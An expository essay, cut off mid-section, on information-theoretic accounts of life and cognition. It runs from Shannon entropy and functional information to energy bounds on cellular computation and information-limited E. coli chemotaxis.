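# Living systems as information processors: information-based accounts of life and what they imply for cognition

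## What information, computation and cognition mean here

Some biologists, physicists and philosophers hold that living things differ from other matter because they store, transmit and use information. Their accounts cover gene copying, cells' responses to chemicals, nervous systems and, in the broadest versions, whole ecosystems. If a cell processes information, and if thinking is a kind of information processing, then a cell and a mind may have something basic in common. A rival tradition in biology and philosophy also ties mind to life, but through the way an organism builds and maintains itself, and its members deny that organisms work by processing information.

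The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has no nervous system, yet it finds its way towards food. Tkačik and ten Wolde (2025) describe the chemical circuit responsible in *Information Processing in Biochemical Networks*. Receptors on the cell surface bind molecules of an attractive substance. A slower reaction, methylation, recalibrates the receptors so that their activity tracks how fast the concentration is changing rather than how high it is. That activity sets the level of a modified protein, CheY-P, which controls the motors that turn the bacterium's flagella. The cell swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a new direction, and it tumbles less often when the concentration is rising.

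People naturally say that *E. coli* senses, remembers the recent past and chooses between running and tumbling. A chemist could describe the same events as a set of reactions without using those verbs. Whether the bacterium is processing information, thinking, or doing neither depends on what information, computation and cognition mean.

### Entropy and mutual information

Information has an exact sense in communication engineering. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages and looked for a measure of the receiver's uncertainty before the selection arrives. The measure is entropy. For a variable X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x),

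H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a choice among four equally likely options has 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47, because anyone who bets on heads will usually be right. Shannon's own illustration is a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter. If an engineer writes the letters as 0, 10, 110 and 111, the message takes 1.75 binary digits per letter on average, and no other code can do better without losing something.

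Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Here H(X|Y), the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y.

Suppose a sensor reports which of two equally likely conditions holds, food or no food, and is right 90% of the time. Before the report, the uncertainty is 1 bit. After a report of food, the probability of food is 0.9 and of no food 0.1, so the remaining uncertainty is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits. A report of no food leaves the same uncertainty. Each report therefore provides 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits, of information about whether food is present.

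A noisy channel transmits fewer bits of information than the number of binary digits it delivers correctly, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. Shannon gave the example of a line that sends 1,000 binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. About 990 digits a second arrive correctly, but the line transmits only 919 bits of information a second. If the noise were so heavy that the output had nothing to do with the input, half the digits would still match by chance, but the receiver would do as well by tossing a coin.

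Mutual information depends on the surroundings as well as on the sensor. If food is present only 1% of the time, the same sensor carries about 0.025 bits, since eleven out of twelve of its food reports are false alarms. Channel capacity removes this dependence because it is the largest mutual information that any distribution of inputs can achieve. For the 90% sensor, it is 0.53 bits, reached when food is equally likely to be present or absent. Shannon proved that suitable codes can transmit through a noisy channel at any rate below capacity with as few errors as one likes, and that no code can do so above capacity. The codes that approach this limit work on long sequences, and the resulting delay may be too long for a cell that has to respond within seconds. For signals that vary over time, Tkačik and ten Wolde use an information rate, which is the mutual information between the histories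 of the input and output divided by the duration, in bits per second.

One further result matters for cells, because their signals pass through many chemical steps. Let X influence Y and Y influence Z. Lecture notes from TTIC, the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, give the condition for a chain of this kind: Z depends on X only by way of Y. The data-processing inequality then holds:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

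Xie, in notes for a Duke University course, summarizes the data processing inequality as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference." If the 90% sensor passes its report to a relay that is also right 90% of the time, the final report is right 82% of the time and carries only 0.32 bits. In the same way, no reaction inside a bacterium can recover what the receptors missed. Later steps can still help, for example by amplifying a signal or discarding the part the cell has no use for. The inequality does not apply if a later step has its own access to the source, for instance through a second type of receptor.

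### What Shannon's measure leaves out

Shannon deliberately set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem", because a telephone line has to work for every message, whatever it is about. The sensor would also carry 0.53 bits if it were wrong 90% of the time, since its reports could be reversed, but a cell that acted on them uncorrected would starve. Mutual information is also symmetric, so food carries as much information about the sensor as the sensor carries about food. It exists wherever there is correlation. The width of a tree's rings carries information about past rainfall, and so does the depth of a puddle. Living things therefore do contain information in Shannon's sense, but this does not distinguish them from nonliving things.

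Shannon and Weaver (1949), in *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, distinguished a technical problem (how accurately do the symbols arrive?), a semantic problem (how precisely do they convey the intended meaning?) and a problem of effectiveness (does the meaning affect conduct in the intended way?). The mathematics applies directly only to the technical problem. Biologists mostly care about effectiveness, such as whether a signal changes how *E. coli* swims in a way that keeps it fed. Davies (2020), in *Does new physics lurk inside living matter?*, makes the general point that meaning or context is critical in biology. Because the original mathematics doesn't address this, later researchers have tried to measure the information that matters to an organism, under names such as semantic information. Tkačik and ten Wolde recall that Shannon himself, in an essay some years after the original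 paper, called for restraint in applying the theory outside communications engineering.

### Computation and the mind

Carrying information and computing are different things. A telephone wire carries information but computes nothing, as computing is ordinarily understood. Shannon mentions a machine that computes the successive digits of π but produces no information. Its output has zero entropy because nothing about the sequence is uncertain.

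The standard definition of computation comes from the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an idealised machine with a tape of squares, a finite set of symbols and a finite set of internal states. The machine reads one square at a time. For each combination of state and symbol, a table fixes what the machine writes, whether it moves, and which state it enters next. A two-line table is enough to add one to a number written as a row of 1s. If the machine reads a 1, it leaves the 1 and moves right; if it reads a 0, it writes a 1 and stops. If it starts at the left end of 111, it finishes with 1111.

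The Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person could calculate by following exact rules with paper and pencil, without any insight. Because the thesis is about human calculation, it does not imply that a brain, a cell or any other physical system is a computer.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, recent writers in the philosophy of mind often misunderstand the thesis. The usual error, called the Church–Turing fallacy, is to infer from the thesis that mental processes must be computations. In The Brains Blog's *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, a philosopher describes his astonishment at finding this error in an encyclopedia entry on artificial intelligence published under his name. The claim that minds or organisms compute needs a separate argument.

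In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975) used pain as a test case. He proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism, defined by its relations to sensory inputs, behaviour and the organism's other states, whereas other philosophers identified it with a physical and chemical state of the brain. He described this functional organisation precisely as a probabilistic automaton, a generalised Turing machine whose table gives, for each state and set of sensory inputs, the *probabilities* of the next state and of the movements that follow. A creature can feel pain if it has the right kind of table, and it is in pain when it receives certain inputs. The table must include something like a set of preferences, some capacity to learn from experience, and sensors for damage to the body. Putnam also required that no part of the creature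 have such a table of its own, which prevents a swarm of bees from counting as a single creature in pain.

Putnam's main argument against identifying mental states with brain states is that animals with very different bodies can have the same mental state. If pain is a brain state, then mammals, reptiles and octopuses must all share one physical-chemical state that no creature incapable of pain could be in. If the theory is meant to cover all mental states, a single counterexample would refute it, such as hunger having one chemistry in the octopus and another in the mammal. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that a counterexample exists. He argued that shared functional organisation is more likely than shared chemistry because people recognise hunger by behaviour, and similar behaviour is some reason to suspect similar organisation but a much weaker reason to suspect similar chemistry.

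The argument is a good one against the brain-state theory, but it gives less support to the computational theory of mind. Functionalism defines a mental state by what it does, which may or may not be computation. The computational theory adds that cognition is computation over internal states, whatever material carries it out.

This view does not confine minds to brains, and one could easily write a small probabilistic table for the runs and tumbles of *E. coli*. But Putnam remarked that *everything* is a probabilistic automaton under some description, so having a table does not set the bacterium apart. Two questions remain open. One is whether its table is of the right kind, which depends partly on whether a single cell learns. The other is what would make a computational description of the bacterium true and not just possible, which theories of physical computation try to settle.

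### Where the informational view of life began

The idea that heredity works by a code is slightly older than Shannon's theory. In February 1943 Erwin Schrödinger, a founder of quantum mechanics, gave public lectures in Dublin on physics and the living cell. *What is Life?* (Schrödinger, 1944), the book that followed, describes the problem of how genes stay stable. Schrödinger estimated that a gene occupies a cube no more than about 300 ångströms (30 millionths of a millimetre) across and contains at most a few million atoms. The regularities of ordinary physics are averages over far larger numbers of atoms, and heat disorders small groups of them. Yet families pass on their traits for centuries.

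Schrödinger's solution, taken largely from the physicist Max Delbrück, was that a gene is a single large molecule. Its chemical bonds hold the atoms in one arrangement until a rare disturbance shifts them into another, and that change is a mutation. He called such a molecule an aperiodic crystal, meaning that it is as solid as an ordinary crystal but does not repeat one pattern. He compared it to a Raphael tapestry, and an ordinary crystal to wallpaper.

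A structure that does not repeat can hold a great deal of information. Schrödinger noted that the two signs of Morse code, in groups of up to four, allow thirty combinations, while five signs in groups of up to 25 allow about 3.7 × 10¹⁷. Choosing one of that many equally likely combinations amounts to about 58 bits, in the units Shannon introduced four years later. A speck of matter could therefore contain what Schrödinger called a code-script for an organism's whole development. He also held that the chromosomes carry out the script, as "architect's plan and builder's craft" in one. Biologists have since separated the two roles, because DNA specifies proteins and other machinery in the cell builds them.

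He also thought the gene was probably a protein. *Perspectives*, an essay on the Nobel Prize website, points out the irony that Oswald Avery was identifying DNA as the hereditary material just as the book came out.

Nicholson (2025), in *What Is Life? Revisited*, documents that several founders of molecular biology acknowledged the influence of Schrödinger's *What Is Life?*. They included James Watson, Francis Crick and Maurice Wilkins, who shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA. Crick wrote to Schrödinger in August 1953 to tell him so. But Nicholson argues that Schrödinger's emphasis on the rigidity of the hereditary material encouraged biologists to see the cell as a deterministic machine, a picture that fits experimental findings less and less well.

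The discovery of the double helix showed that the code-script was a sequence of four kinds of base. By the mid-1960s biologists had worked out the genetic code, the table that assigns an amino acid (a building block of proteins) or a stop signal to each triplet of bases. In Davies's example, the triplet CGT stands for arginine. Shannon's theory fits this table well. There are 64 triplets, so each can carry up to 6 bits, but the table assigns only twenty amino acids and a stop signal, which is at most 4.4 bits. Several triplets stand for arginine, and you can't tell from the finished protein which one the gene contained. The calculation doesn't measure whether the protein is useful to the cell.

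### Two families of answer

Unlike entropy, cognition has no agreed definition. Some authors reserve the word for animals with nervous systems, and others extend it to any organism that senses, remembers and decides. Much of this disagreement comes from two different views of what life is.

Some accounts hold that living is processing information. Davies quotes an informal slogan, "Life = Matter + Information", and adds that it will explain nothing until someone has a formal theory that couples matter and information. On this view, *E. coli* does on a small scale what brains do on a large one, and whether it thinks depends on how elaborate processing has to be to count as thinking.

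The other family of accounts holds that to live is to produce oneself, and that cognition begins with this self-production. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word autopoiesis for a form of organisation in which a system's processes make the components and boundary that those processes need. On this view, food matters to *E. coli* because the cell has to keep rebuilding itself, and the bits describe an observer's measurements of it.

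## The claim that living is information processing at every scale

In the 1990s the biologist Dennis Bray described the proteins in a living cell as the elements of a computer. Farnsworth, Nelson and Gershenson (2012), in *Living is information processing*, extended this idea to organisms, ecosystems and the whole planet. They argued that living is information processing and that its only overall function is to perpetuate itself. In their account, life filters information at one level of organisation and combines it into new information at the next. DNA is only part of an organism's memory, because the states of its other molecules and of the surrounding ecosystem also store information.

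### From differences to computation

Farnsworth and colleagues began with a definition of information that involves no sender or receiver. They took the idea that one bit is one difference from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. A black-and-white image of k pixels contains at most k − 1 differences. A recognisable picture contains fewer because neighbouring pixels often match. A computer can therefore compress it by recording only the places where the colour changes. The length of the shortest possible description is the picture's algorithmic information content. Farnsworth and colleagues applied the same measure to physical objects, so the arrangement of atoms that makes a key a key is information even if nobody describes it. Shannon's entropy, by contrast, measures a set of possible messages, not a single object. Farnsworth later distinguished the two senses explicitly in *How Organisms Gained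 Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*.

Farnsworth and colleagues call information effective when it causes a persistent change in the wider system. Most of the information in an object has no such effect. Two keys with different scratches can open the same lock, because only the shape of the cut matters. The lock and the key each provide the context that makes the other's shape effective, as do an enzyme and the molecule it acts on.

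Many such pairs can form a network. When a hormone binds to a receptor on a cell's surface, the receptor activates a protein inside the cell, which activates an enzyme, which produces many copies of a second signalling molecule. These copies may change the cell's chemistry, its response to other signals, or which genes it uses. Because proteins switch one another on and off, the response depends on the combination of signals. Farnsworth and colleagues call this computation, which they define as any logical combination of information that produces information. They say it is mostly "fixed" computing, in which the device's structure determines its task. For example, a two-line Turing machine that adds one to a number is fixed, whereas a universal computer can run any program.

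Each network can then be a component of a larger one. Farnsworth and colleagues list ten levels, from the surfaces of molecules through DNA sequences, molecular networks, cell structures, cells, organs, organisms, populations and ecological communities to life as a whole. They regard only the cell as a real unit, because every known living thing consists of cells, and the other nine levels as an observer's way of dividing up a continuous system. At the top level, they interpret the world's ecosystems as a single network computer that takes the planet's physical and chemical state as input and outputs an adjustment that keeps this state in balance.

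### Function as a contribution to persistence

Calling a lock, a cell and a planet information processors explains little about why some information matters more than the rest. Farnsworth and colleagues therefore define an attribute of a component as functional if it makes the whole system persist for longer, or in a wider range of conditions, than it would without that attribute. The component's functional information is the information that gives it the attribute. In *E. coli*, the shape of a receptor that binds a food molecule would be functional, because a cell without it would find less food, but a variation in the receptor protein that made no difference to the cell would not be.

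Two older theories of function led them to this definition. The philosopher Robert Cummins held that a component's function is its contribution to something the whole system can do. Critics objected that a lump of dirt in a pipe would then have a function if it happened to act as a valve. Other philosophers replied that a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. This rules out the dirt, but it also rules out functions in ecosystems unless ecosystems evolve by natural selection, which nobody has established. Farnsworth and colleagues treat natural selection as a special case of a wider principle, that stable arrangements outlast unstable ones. Their definition does not fully solve the problem of the dirt, which would still have a function if it helped the pipe persist by stopping it from bursting.

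### Counting functional information

The biologist Jack Szostak proposed a way to put a number on function in 2003, which Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, developed with him. One chooses a function x and a level of performance Eₓ, and finds the fraction F(Eₓ) of all possible configurations that perform at least that well. The functional information is

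I(Eₓ) = −log₂ F(Eₓ).

Functional information is 1 bit if half of all sequences do the job, and 10 bits if one in 1,024 does. Hazen and colleagues give the example of a ten-letter message that should bring the fire brigade to Main Street. They guess that about 1,000 of the 26¹⁰ possible strings would work, including some with spelling mistakes, which gives about 37 bits.

Szostak and Anthony Keefe had already estimated such a fraction for proteins in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library* (2001). They made 6 × 10¹² proteins, each a random chain of 80 amino acids, and repeatedly selected those that stuck to ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel. They found four new ATP-binding proteins that appeared unrelated to any known protein, and estimated that about one random sequence in 10¹¹ binds ATP. The functional information is therefore log₂ 10¹¹, or about 36.5 bits. Specifying one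 particular chain of 80 amino acids takes about 346 bits, so binding ATP leaves most of the sequence free to vary.

Brem (2001), in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins*, noted that the first proteins selected seemed to bind ATP with the help of the RNA strand that the experimenters had attached to each protein. Proteins that work alone may be rarer, but because information is measured on a logarithmic scale, a tenfold lower frequency would add only 3.3 bits. Estimates for ribozymes, RNA molecules that speed up chemical reactions, are similar. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* puts the frequency of some working types at about one in 10¹² or 10¹³, or roughly 40 to 43 bits.

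Szostak's number depends on how well the molecule has to perform. Hazen and colleagues report that among RNA molecules that bind GTP, a relative of ATP, binding ten times as strongly takes about 10 more bits, because such sequences are about a thousand times rarer. The number also depends on the chosen function, and a molecule with many bits for one reaction may have none for another. It therefore measures how rare a chosen ability is, and it matches functional information as Farnsworth and colleagues mean it only if the ability chosen is that of helping the whole system persist.

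That is much harder to measure in anything larger than a molecule, because it requires knowing how well every possible alternative would do. *Metabolism, information, and viability in a simulated physically-plausible protocell* (2024) reports an attempt for a simulated precursor of a cell. The full set of possible strands was far too large to search, and the analysis covered only 160.

For whole genomes, Farnsworth and colleagues relied on a different method, from *The calculation of information and organismal complexity* (Jiang and Xu, 2010), which estimates the minimum genomic information needed to construct an organism. The estimates rise from thousands of bits for viruses to hundreds of millions for humans, and Jiang and Xu count about 13% of the human genome as functional. Leaving out the rest matters because much DNA consists of repeats and the remains of genetic parasites, which makes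 total genome length a poor guide to complexity. But the main support for the method is that its results agree with biologists' intuitive ranking of organisms, which is a weak test. Farnsworth and colleagues concluded that functional information "can be quantified at every level of life", a claim that goes well beyond these cases.

### Counting operations and their energy cost

Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, tried to work out how much processing life does. Their unit, the "bio-op", is an elementary molecular change with a biological function, such as forming or breaking a chemical bond in metabolism. They estimated that photosynthesis captures 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ watts of sunlight and that a bio-op takes about 0.1 to 1 electronvolt of energy. Dividing the captured power by the energy per bio-op gives 10³³ to 10³⁵ bio-ops per second for all life on Earth.

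For one human body they estimate 10²⁰ to 10²² per second, about the same as their figure for all the world's digital computers. The comparison is uneven because it counts every bond in the body but only the logical operations of a computer, each of which involves switching many transistors.

Lloyd and Reilly put the brain's share of the body's bio-ops at a few percent at most. They multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by ten firings a second, 1,000 synapses per neuron and 10,000 signalling molecules per synapse to get 10¹⁹ bio-ops per second. However, their figure for the whole body does not follow from their own inputs. They assume that the body uses 100 watts, that 1 to 10% of this goes directly into bio-ops, and that each bio-op takes 0.1 to 1 electronvolt, which gives about 6 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²⁰ per second. The brain's total is about 2% of the highest figure but exceeds the lowest, so a small neural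 share is possible but these numbers do not establish it.

The answer also depends heavily on what one counts. The brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second if each firing of a neuron or synapse is one operation, but a few trillion if only the information in the neurons' firing patterns counts. Lloyd and Reilly wrote their paper after trying to verify an earlier estimate by the physicist Philip Kurian. His lower and upper bounds for the whole history of life differ by about twenty orders of magnitude, because he counted flashes of light in cell fibres for the lower bound and the entire mass-energy of organisms for the upper.

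The laws of physics set a minimum energy use for some operations. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, considered what happens when a bit is erased. A memory that was equally likely to hold 0 or 1 ends up holding 0, so its entropy falls. The second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much, so the memory must release heat. The minimum is kT ln 2 per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

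Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017), in *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells*, used a more general version. If all of a system's states have the same energy, the least work that can turn one probability distribution P₀ into another, P₁, is

kT[S(P₀) − S(P₁)],

where S is Shannon's entropy with natural logarithms. Erasing a bit that is already 90% likely to be 1 therefore costs at least 0.47 times Landauer's figure, because its entropy is only 0.47 bits.

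Kempes and colleagues applied the formula to ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins from the instructions in RNA. Each position in a protein could hold any of 20 amino acids, and the ribosome selects the right one, so the minimum energy is kT ln 20, or 1.24 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, per amino acid. The cell uses four molecules of ATP, or 3.17 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about 26 times the minimum. By the same reasoning, copying DNA uses about 165 times its minimum. They also cite estimates that synapses use between 10⁵ and 10⁸ times theirs.

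The factor of 26 slightly understates the ribosome's efficiency, because the calculation ignores the energy needed to collect amino acids floating freely in three dimensions. It is also not evidence that natural selection favoured efficient computation, since, as Kempes and colleagues acknowledge, most chemical processes able to do the same job might be about as efficient. They also found that the smallest bacteria use over ten times as much energy per useful amino acid as the largest, because they constantly replace damaged proteins, yet small cells make up a huge share of life on Earth.

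A bio-op uses about 6 to 56 times Landauer's bound, but this ratio is not an efficiency, because nobody has specified which bits a breaking bond erases. Kempes and colleagues could calculate an efficiency because they specified the possible starting states and the required result. They reserved the word "computation" for processes that are reliable, repeatable and easy to model as digital operations.

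### What sets life apart

Lloyd and Reilly state that all physical systems contain and process information, and that "The universe computes." Farnsworth and colleagues likewise call computation ubiquitous. The triviality objection is that if a rock also processes information, processing information cannot be what makes something alive.

Farnsworth and colleagues argue that life is special because of its functional information. They contrast life with a crystal, which is static, has a regular pattern that can be described briefly, and does not change its surroundings in ways that help it last. A whirlpool is harder to distinguish from life because its pattern persists as water flows through it, and they accept that it maintains the information necessary for its own maintenance. But it cannot make its own components or preserve the conditions it needs when its surroundings change.

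This does separate a whirlpool from a bacterium, but through self-production. Farnsworth and colleagues call self-production autopoiesis, a word from Maturana and Varela, but describe it as following a program, which Maturana and Varela would reject. Farnsworth and colleagues say that a living system needs at least autopoiesis, an unbroken boundary, and cognition, by which they mean detecting and selecting particular items from the environment. Only cognition is obviously information processing. They could reply that self-production is too, since it consists of patterns that create patterns, but the whirlpool also processes information in that broad sense.

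Functional information does not remove the difficulty. By the persistence definition, anything that helps a structure last has a function, whether or not the structure is alive. Hazen and colleagues suggested applying Szostak's measure to sand dunes. In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, the astrobiologist Michael Wong and colleagues proposed that a function can be as general as stability, so a dune's degree of function could be the smallest disturbance that destroys it. This breadth is useful to them because they wanted a law of evolution that also covers nonliving systems, but it is a problem for anyone who wants function to distinguish living from nonliving things. Farnsworth and colleagues at one point restrict functional information to information that plays a role in supporting life. That excludes dunes, but it presupposes the distinction the term was supposed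 to explain.

Later answers rely less on information processing as such. Farnsworth (2022), in *How an information perspective helps overcome the challenge of biology to physics*, starts from the fact that patterns in matter constrain the forces acting there. In living systems, he argues, sets of patterns form loops, so the patterns themselves produce the constraints on forces. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Life*, accept that information theory usefully describes many nonliving systems, but argue that organisms differ because they acquire information about their environment and use it to stay viable, whereas a hurricane keeps going without doing so. They offer this as a distinctive feature of life, not a definition. This position is more defensible because an experimenter can interfere with a system's access to information and see whether its survival suffers.

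### Functions in ecosystems

Natural selection explains why hearts pump blood. But ecosystems do not reproduce, and most philosophers doubt that they are generally units of selection. Dussault and Bouchard (2025), in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology*, examine whether a broader theory of selection could explain functions in ecosystems. The philosopher Justin Garson allows functions to come from selection among things that merely last for different lengths of time. To avoid giving functions to pebbles that erode at different rates on a beach, he requires that the things affect one another's access to shared resources.

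Dussault and Bouchard think it is unclear whether ecosystems meet this condition, but their main argument is about what ecologists use the word to explain. When ecologists say that a bacterium's role is to fix nitrogen, they are explaining how the ecosystem reliably recycles nutrients, not why the bacterium is there. An account that links roles to the persistence of the ecosystem fits this use better and doesn't require a history of selection. This supports Farnsworth and colleagues' very similar definition.

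A drawback is that the system's boundaries are vague. An ecosystem that changes from grassland to forest has persisted in one sense and ended in another, so one must first decide which state counts. Clark (2025), in *Why the Liberality Criterion Is Dysfunctional for Theories of Ecological Function*, imagines three species living on an island and a fourth that visits occasionally. None of the four leading theories, including the persistence account, settles whether the visitor has a function there. Clark concludes that a theory need not draw a sharp line as long as it improves understanding. That is reasonable for explanations, but it does not help anyone measure functional information in bits, because the count depends on what they include.

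Farnsworth and his co-workers had tried such a measurement on a computer model of the Northeast Atlantic fish community. They removed parts of its food web step by step and recorded its productivity at each stage to estimate how much function changes with the network's information content. This shows that one can do the calculation, but only in a model, and productivity is not the same as persistence. In *Unifying concepts of biological function from molecules to ecosystems*, Farnsworth, Albantakis and Caruso (2017) later proposed a more exact definition, which treats an ecosystem as a set of functional relationships that sustain one another and measures function in biomass. This gives ecologists a common unit, but it no longer measures function in bits.

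### Whether calling chemistry computation adds a prediction

Biologists and philosophers have long disagreed about informational language in biology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information*, some regard it as a crucial advance, while others see almost every use of it as a serious error.

Farnsworth and colleagues mainly claim that their view unifies existing knowledge, from biochemistry to ecology. They draw one practical conclusion, that seed banks and zoos cannot replace conserving whole communities, because much of the information lies in the interactions between species. But they note that conservationists had already concluded this without the theory.

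They also hold that in living things the program and the machine are the same. In *Biological information*, Jost (2020) agrees that biology lacks the neat separation of hardware, software and input that computer science can assume in theory, but treats this as a complication for applying information theory to organisms. The lack of separation also weakens the analogy with computing, because the idea of a program is useful there largely because one can change the program without changing the machine, and if any self-maintaining structure is its own program, a whirlpool is too.

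Narrower claims are easier to test. Kempes and colleagues calculated the minimum energy that any physical process, whatever its chemistry, needs to turn a random supply of amino acids into a chosen sequence. A ribosome that used less energy than this would have shown that their account of the process was missing something. The minimum follows from entropy, and one could derive it without calling the ribosome a computer. But Kempes and colleagues worked out which entropies to compare by treating protein synthesis as an operation with a specified input and output.

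The National Academies' *Physics of Life* (2022) recounts an older example. Cells match amino acids to their carrier molecules, and carriers to the genetic message, far more accurately than differences in binding energy alone would allow. In the 1970s physicists recognised that both kinds of matching posed the same problem. In John Hopfield's solution, kinetic proofreading, the cell checks each molecule twice and consumes fuel between the checks. If a wrong molecule passes each check one time in a hundred, it passes both about one time in ten thousand. The step between the checks has to be practically irreversible to keep them independent, so the extra accuracy requires energy. Biochemists can test this by measuring how much fuel a cell uses for each molecule it accepts or rejects.

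These predictions concern particular processes with a right and a wrong result. Calling every chemical bond an operation gives no comparable prediction to test. Measurements of signalling are specific in the same way as proofreading, because the number of bits a pathway can carry limits how many conditions a cell can tell apart.

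## How much information cells gather and use

The capacity of a signalling pathway is only an upper limit on the information a cell gets through it. Finding out how much a cell actually gathers, and how much of that affects its behaviour, requires measurements of living cells as they behave. The most complete measurements are of *E. coli* swimming towards food. In a gentle gradient, the bacterium gathers about a hundredth of a bit per second.

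### How *E. coli* climbs a gradient

Chemotaxis is movement in response to chemicals. *E. coli* is too small to measure a reliable difference in concentration between its two ends before collisions with water molecules turn it off course. Endres (2026) explains in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* that the bacterium therefore compares concentrations over time, along each run.

The comparison takes place at clusters of receptors in the cell membrane. CheA, a kinase (an enzyme that adds phosphate groups to other proteins), is attached to these receptors. CheA adds phosphate to CheY, and the resulting CheY-P makes the flagellar motors more likely to reverse, which causes a tumble. Another protein, CheZ, constantly removes the phosphate. When an attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, so CheZ lowers the level of CheY-P in less than a second and the cell keeps running.

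With only these steps, a cell in a rich region would hardly ever tumble, no matter how the concentration changed afterward. According to Encyclopedia.pub, two enzymes prevent this. CheR adds methyl groups to inactive receptors, and CheB removes them from active ones. Methylation reactivates CheA, so the cell returns to its earlier rate of tumbling even though the attractant is still there. This adaptation takes about ten seconds. Because the methylation level lags behind the concentration, it serves as a record of the recent past, and CheA's activity depends on how current binding differs from that record. This is memory in a chemical sense, and whether organisms without brains can also learn is a separate question.

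Over a wide range of concentrations, the pathway responds to relative changes. A rise from 100 to 110 micromolar has about the same effect as a rise from 200 to 220. The signal is therefore

s(t) = d(log c)/dt,

where c is the concentration and the logarithm is natural. For small changes, s is the fraction by which the concentration changes per second. In a gradient that stays constant, the signal comes entirely from the cell's own movement: s = g·vₓ, where vₓ is the cell's speed in the uphill direction and g = d(log c)/dx is the steepness of the gradient. If g is 0.1 per millimetre, the concentration rises by about 10% over a millimetre. A cell that swims straight uphill at 22.6 micrometres a second then meets a rise of only 0.23% per second. If it swims across the gradient, the signal is zero.

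### Separating the signal from the cell's own movement

Ordinary mutual information is misleading here because the cell creates its own signal. A bacterium whose receptors do not work, for example, would tumble at random, and each tumble would change its direction and therefore how fast the concentration around it changes. An observer with a record of that concentration could often work out when the cell had tumbled. The mutual information between signal and behaviour would be above zero, although the cell had sensed nothing.

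Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, avoided this problem by splitting the mutual information rate into two directed parts. One part measures the influence of behaviour on the signal, and the other measures the influence of the signal on behaviour. Each part is a transfer entropy rate. The transfer entropy from signal to behaviour is how much the signal's past reduces uncertainty about what the cell does next, for someone who already knows everything the cell has done so far. As a rate, it is

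I(s→m) = lim (1/dt) · I( m(t+dt) ; {s} | {m} ) as dt → 0,

where m is the cell's state (running or tumbling) and {s} and {m} are the histories of signal and behaviour up to time t. For the bacterium with dead receptors this is zero, because the signal's past does not improve a forecast of its next tumble. A cell can climb a gradient only if the rate is above zero.

### How fast a cell could climb with the information it has

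*E. coli* can climb without being certain whether it is heading uphill or downhill. It tumbles about once a second, so being certain before every tumble would require about one bit per second. A walker who takes 100 steps and chooses the right direction 55% of the time ends up 10 steps ahead on average, and each choice requires only 0.007 bits. If the walker is right 60% of the time, it ends up 20 steps ahead on average and needs 0.029 bits per choice. Twice the progress takes about four times the information, so progress grows with the square root of information.

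Mattingly and colleagues derived an upper limit of this form for a swimming bacterium. They considered every way in which a cell's tumbling rate could depend on past signals and looked for the one that gives the fastest climb for a given information rate. The method comes from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that finds the least information necessary for a result of a given quality. Their limit is

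v_d/v₀ ≤ F · √( ln 2 · I / (12 D_r) ).

Here v_d is the drift speed, the cell's average speed up the gradient, and v₀ is its speed during a run. I is the information rate in bits per second, and ln 2 converts bits into the units of natural logarithms. D_r, the rotational diffusion coefficient, measures how quickly collisions with water molecules turn a running cell. It appears in the denominator because a decision to keep running helps less if the cell soon loses its heading. The measured values imply that D_r is about 0.043 per second.

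The factor F lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the cell's style of swimming:

F = [ (1−p)λ / ((1−p)λ + 2D_r) ] · √( 8 D_r P / λ ),

where λ is the rate at which the cell starts tumbles when there is no gradient, P is the fraction of time it spends running, and p is the degree to which it keeps its old direction after a tumble. For the typical cell in the experiments, F was 0.531. The best swimmer would tumble just often enough for tumbles and water molecules to reorient it equally fast. Typical cells tumble more often than that, so a swimmer with the ideal style could climb up to about 1.9 times as fast with the same information. Frequent tumbling may still be useful in a gel, where a cell has to turn to escape from dead ends.

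With I = 0.01 bits per second, the formula allows a typical cell to climb at about 6% of its run speed.

### Measuring the information rate

The limit also applies if I is the information available at an earlier step in the pathway, because the steps between CheA and the motors cannot add information about the signal (the data-processing inequality). Mattingly and colleagues could therefore measure the information rate at CheA. The measurement required three kinds of data.

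To find out what signals a swimming cell encounters, the researchers first tracked free-swimming bacteria in a uniform solution of MeAsp, an attractant similar to the amino acid aspartate. A cell's speed in any one direction stayed correlated with its earlier speed for about 1.2 seconds. Bacteria swim almost the same way in a shallow gradient, so multiplying the statistics of this movement by g², the square of the gradient's steepness, gives the statistics of the signal.

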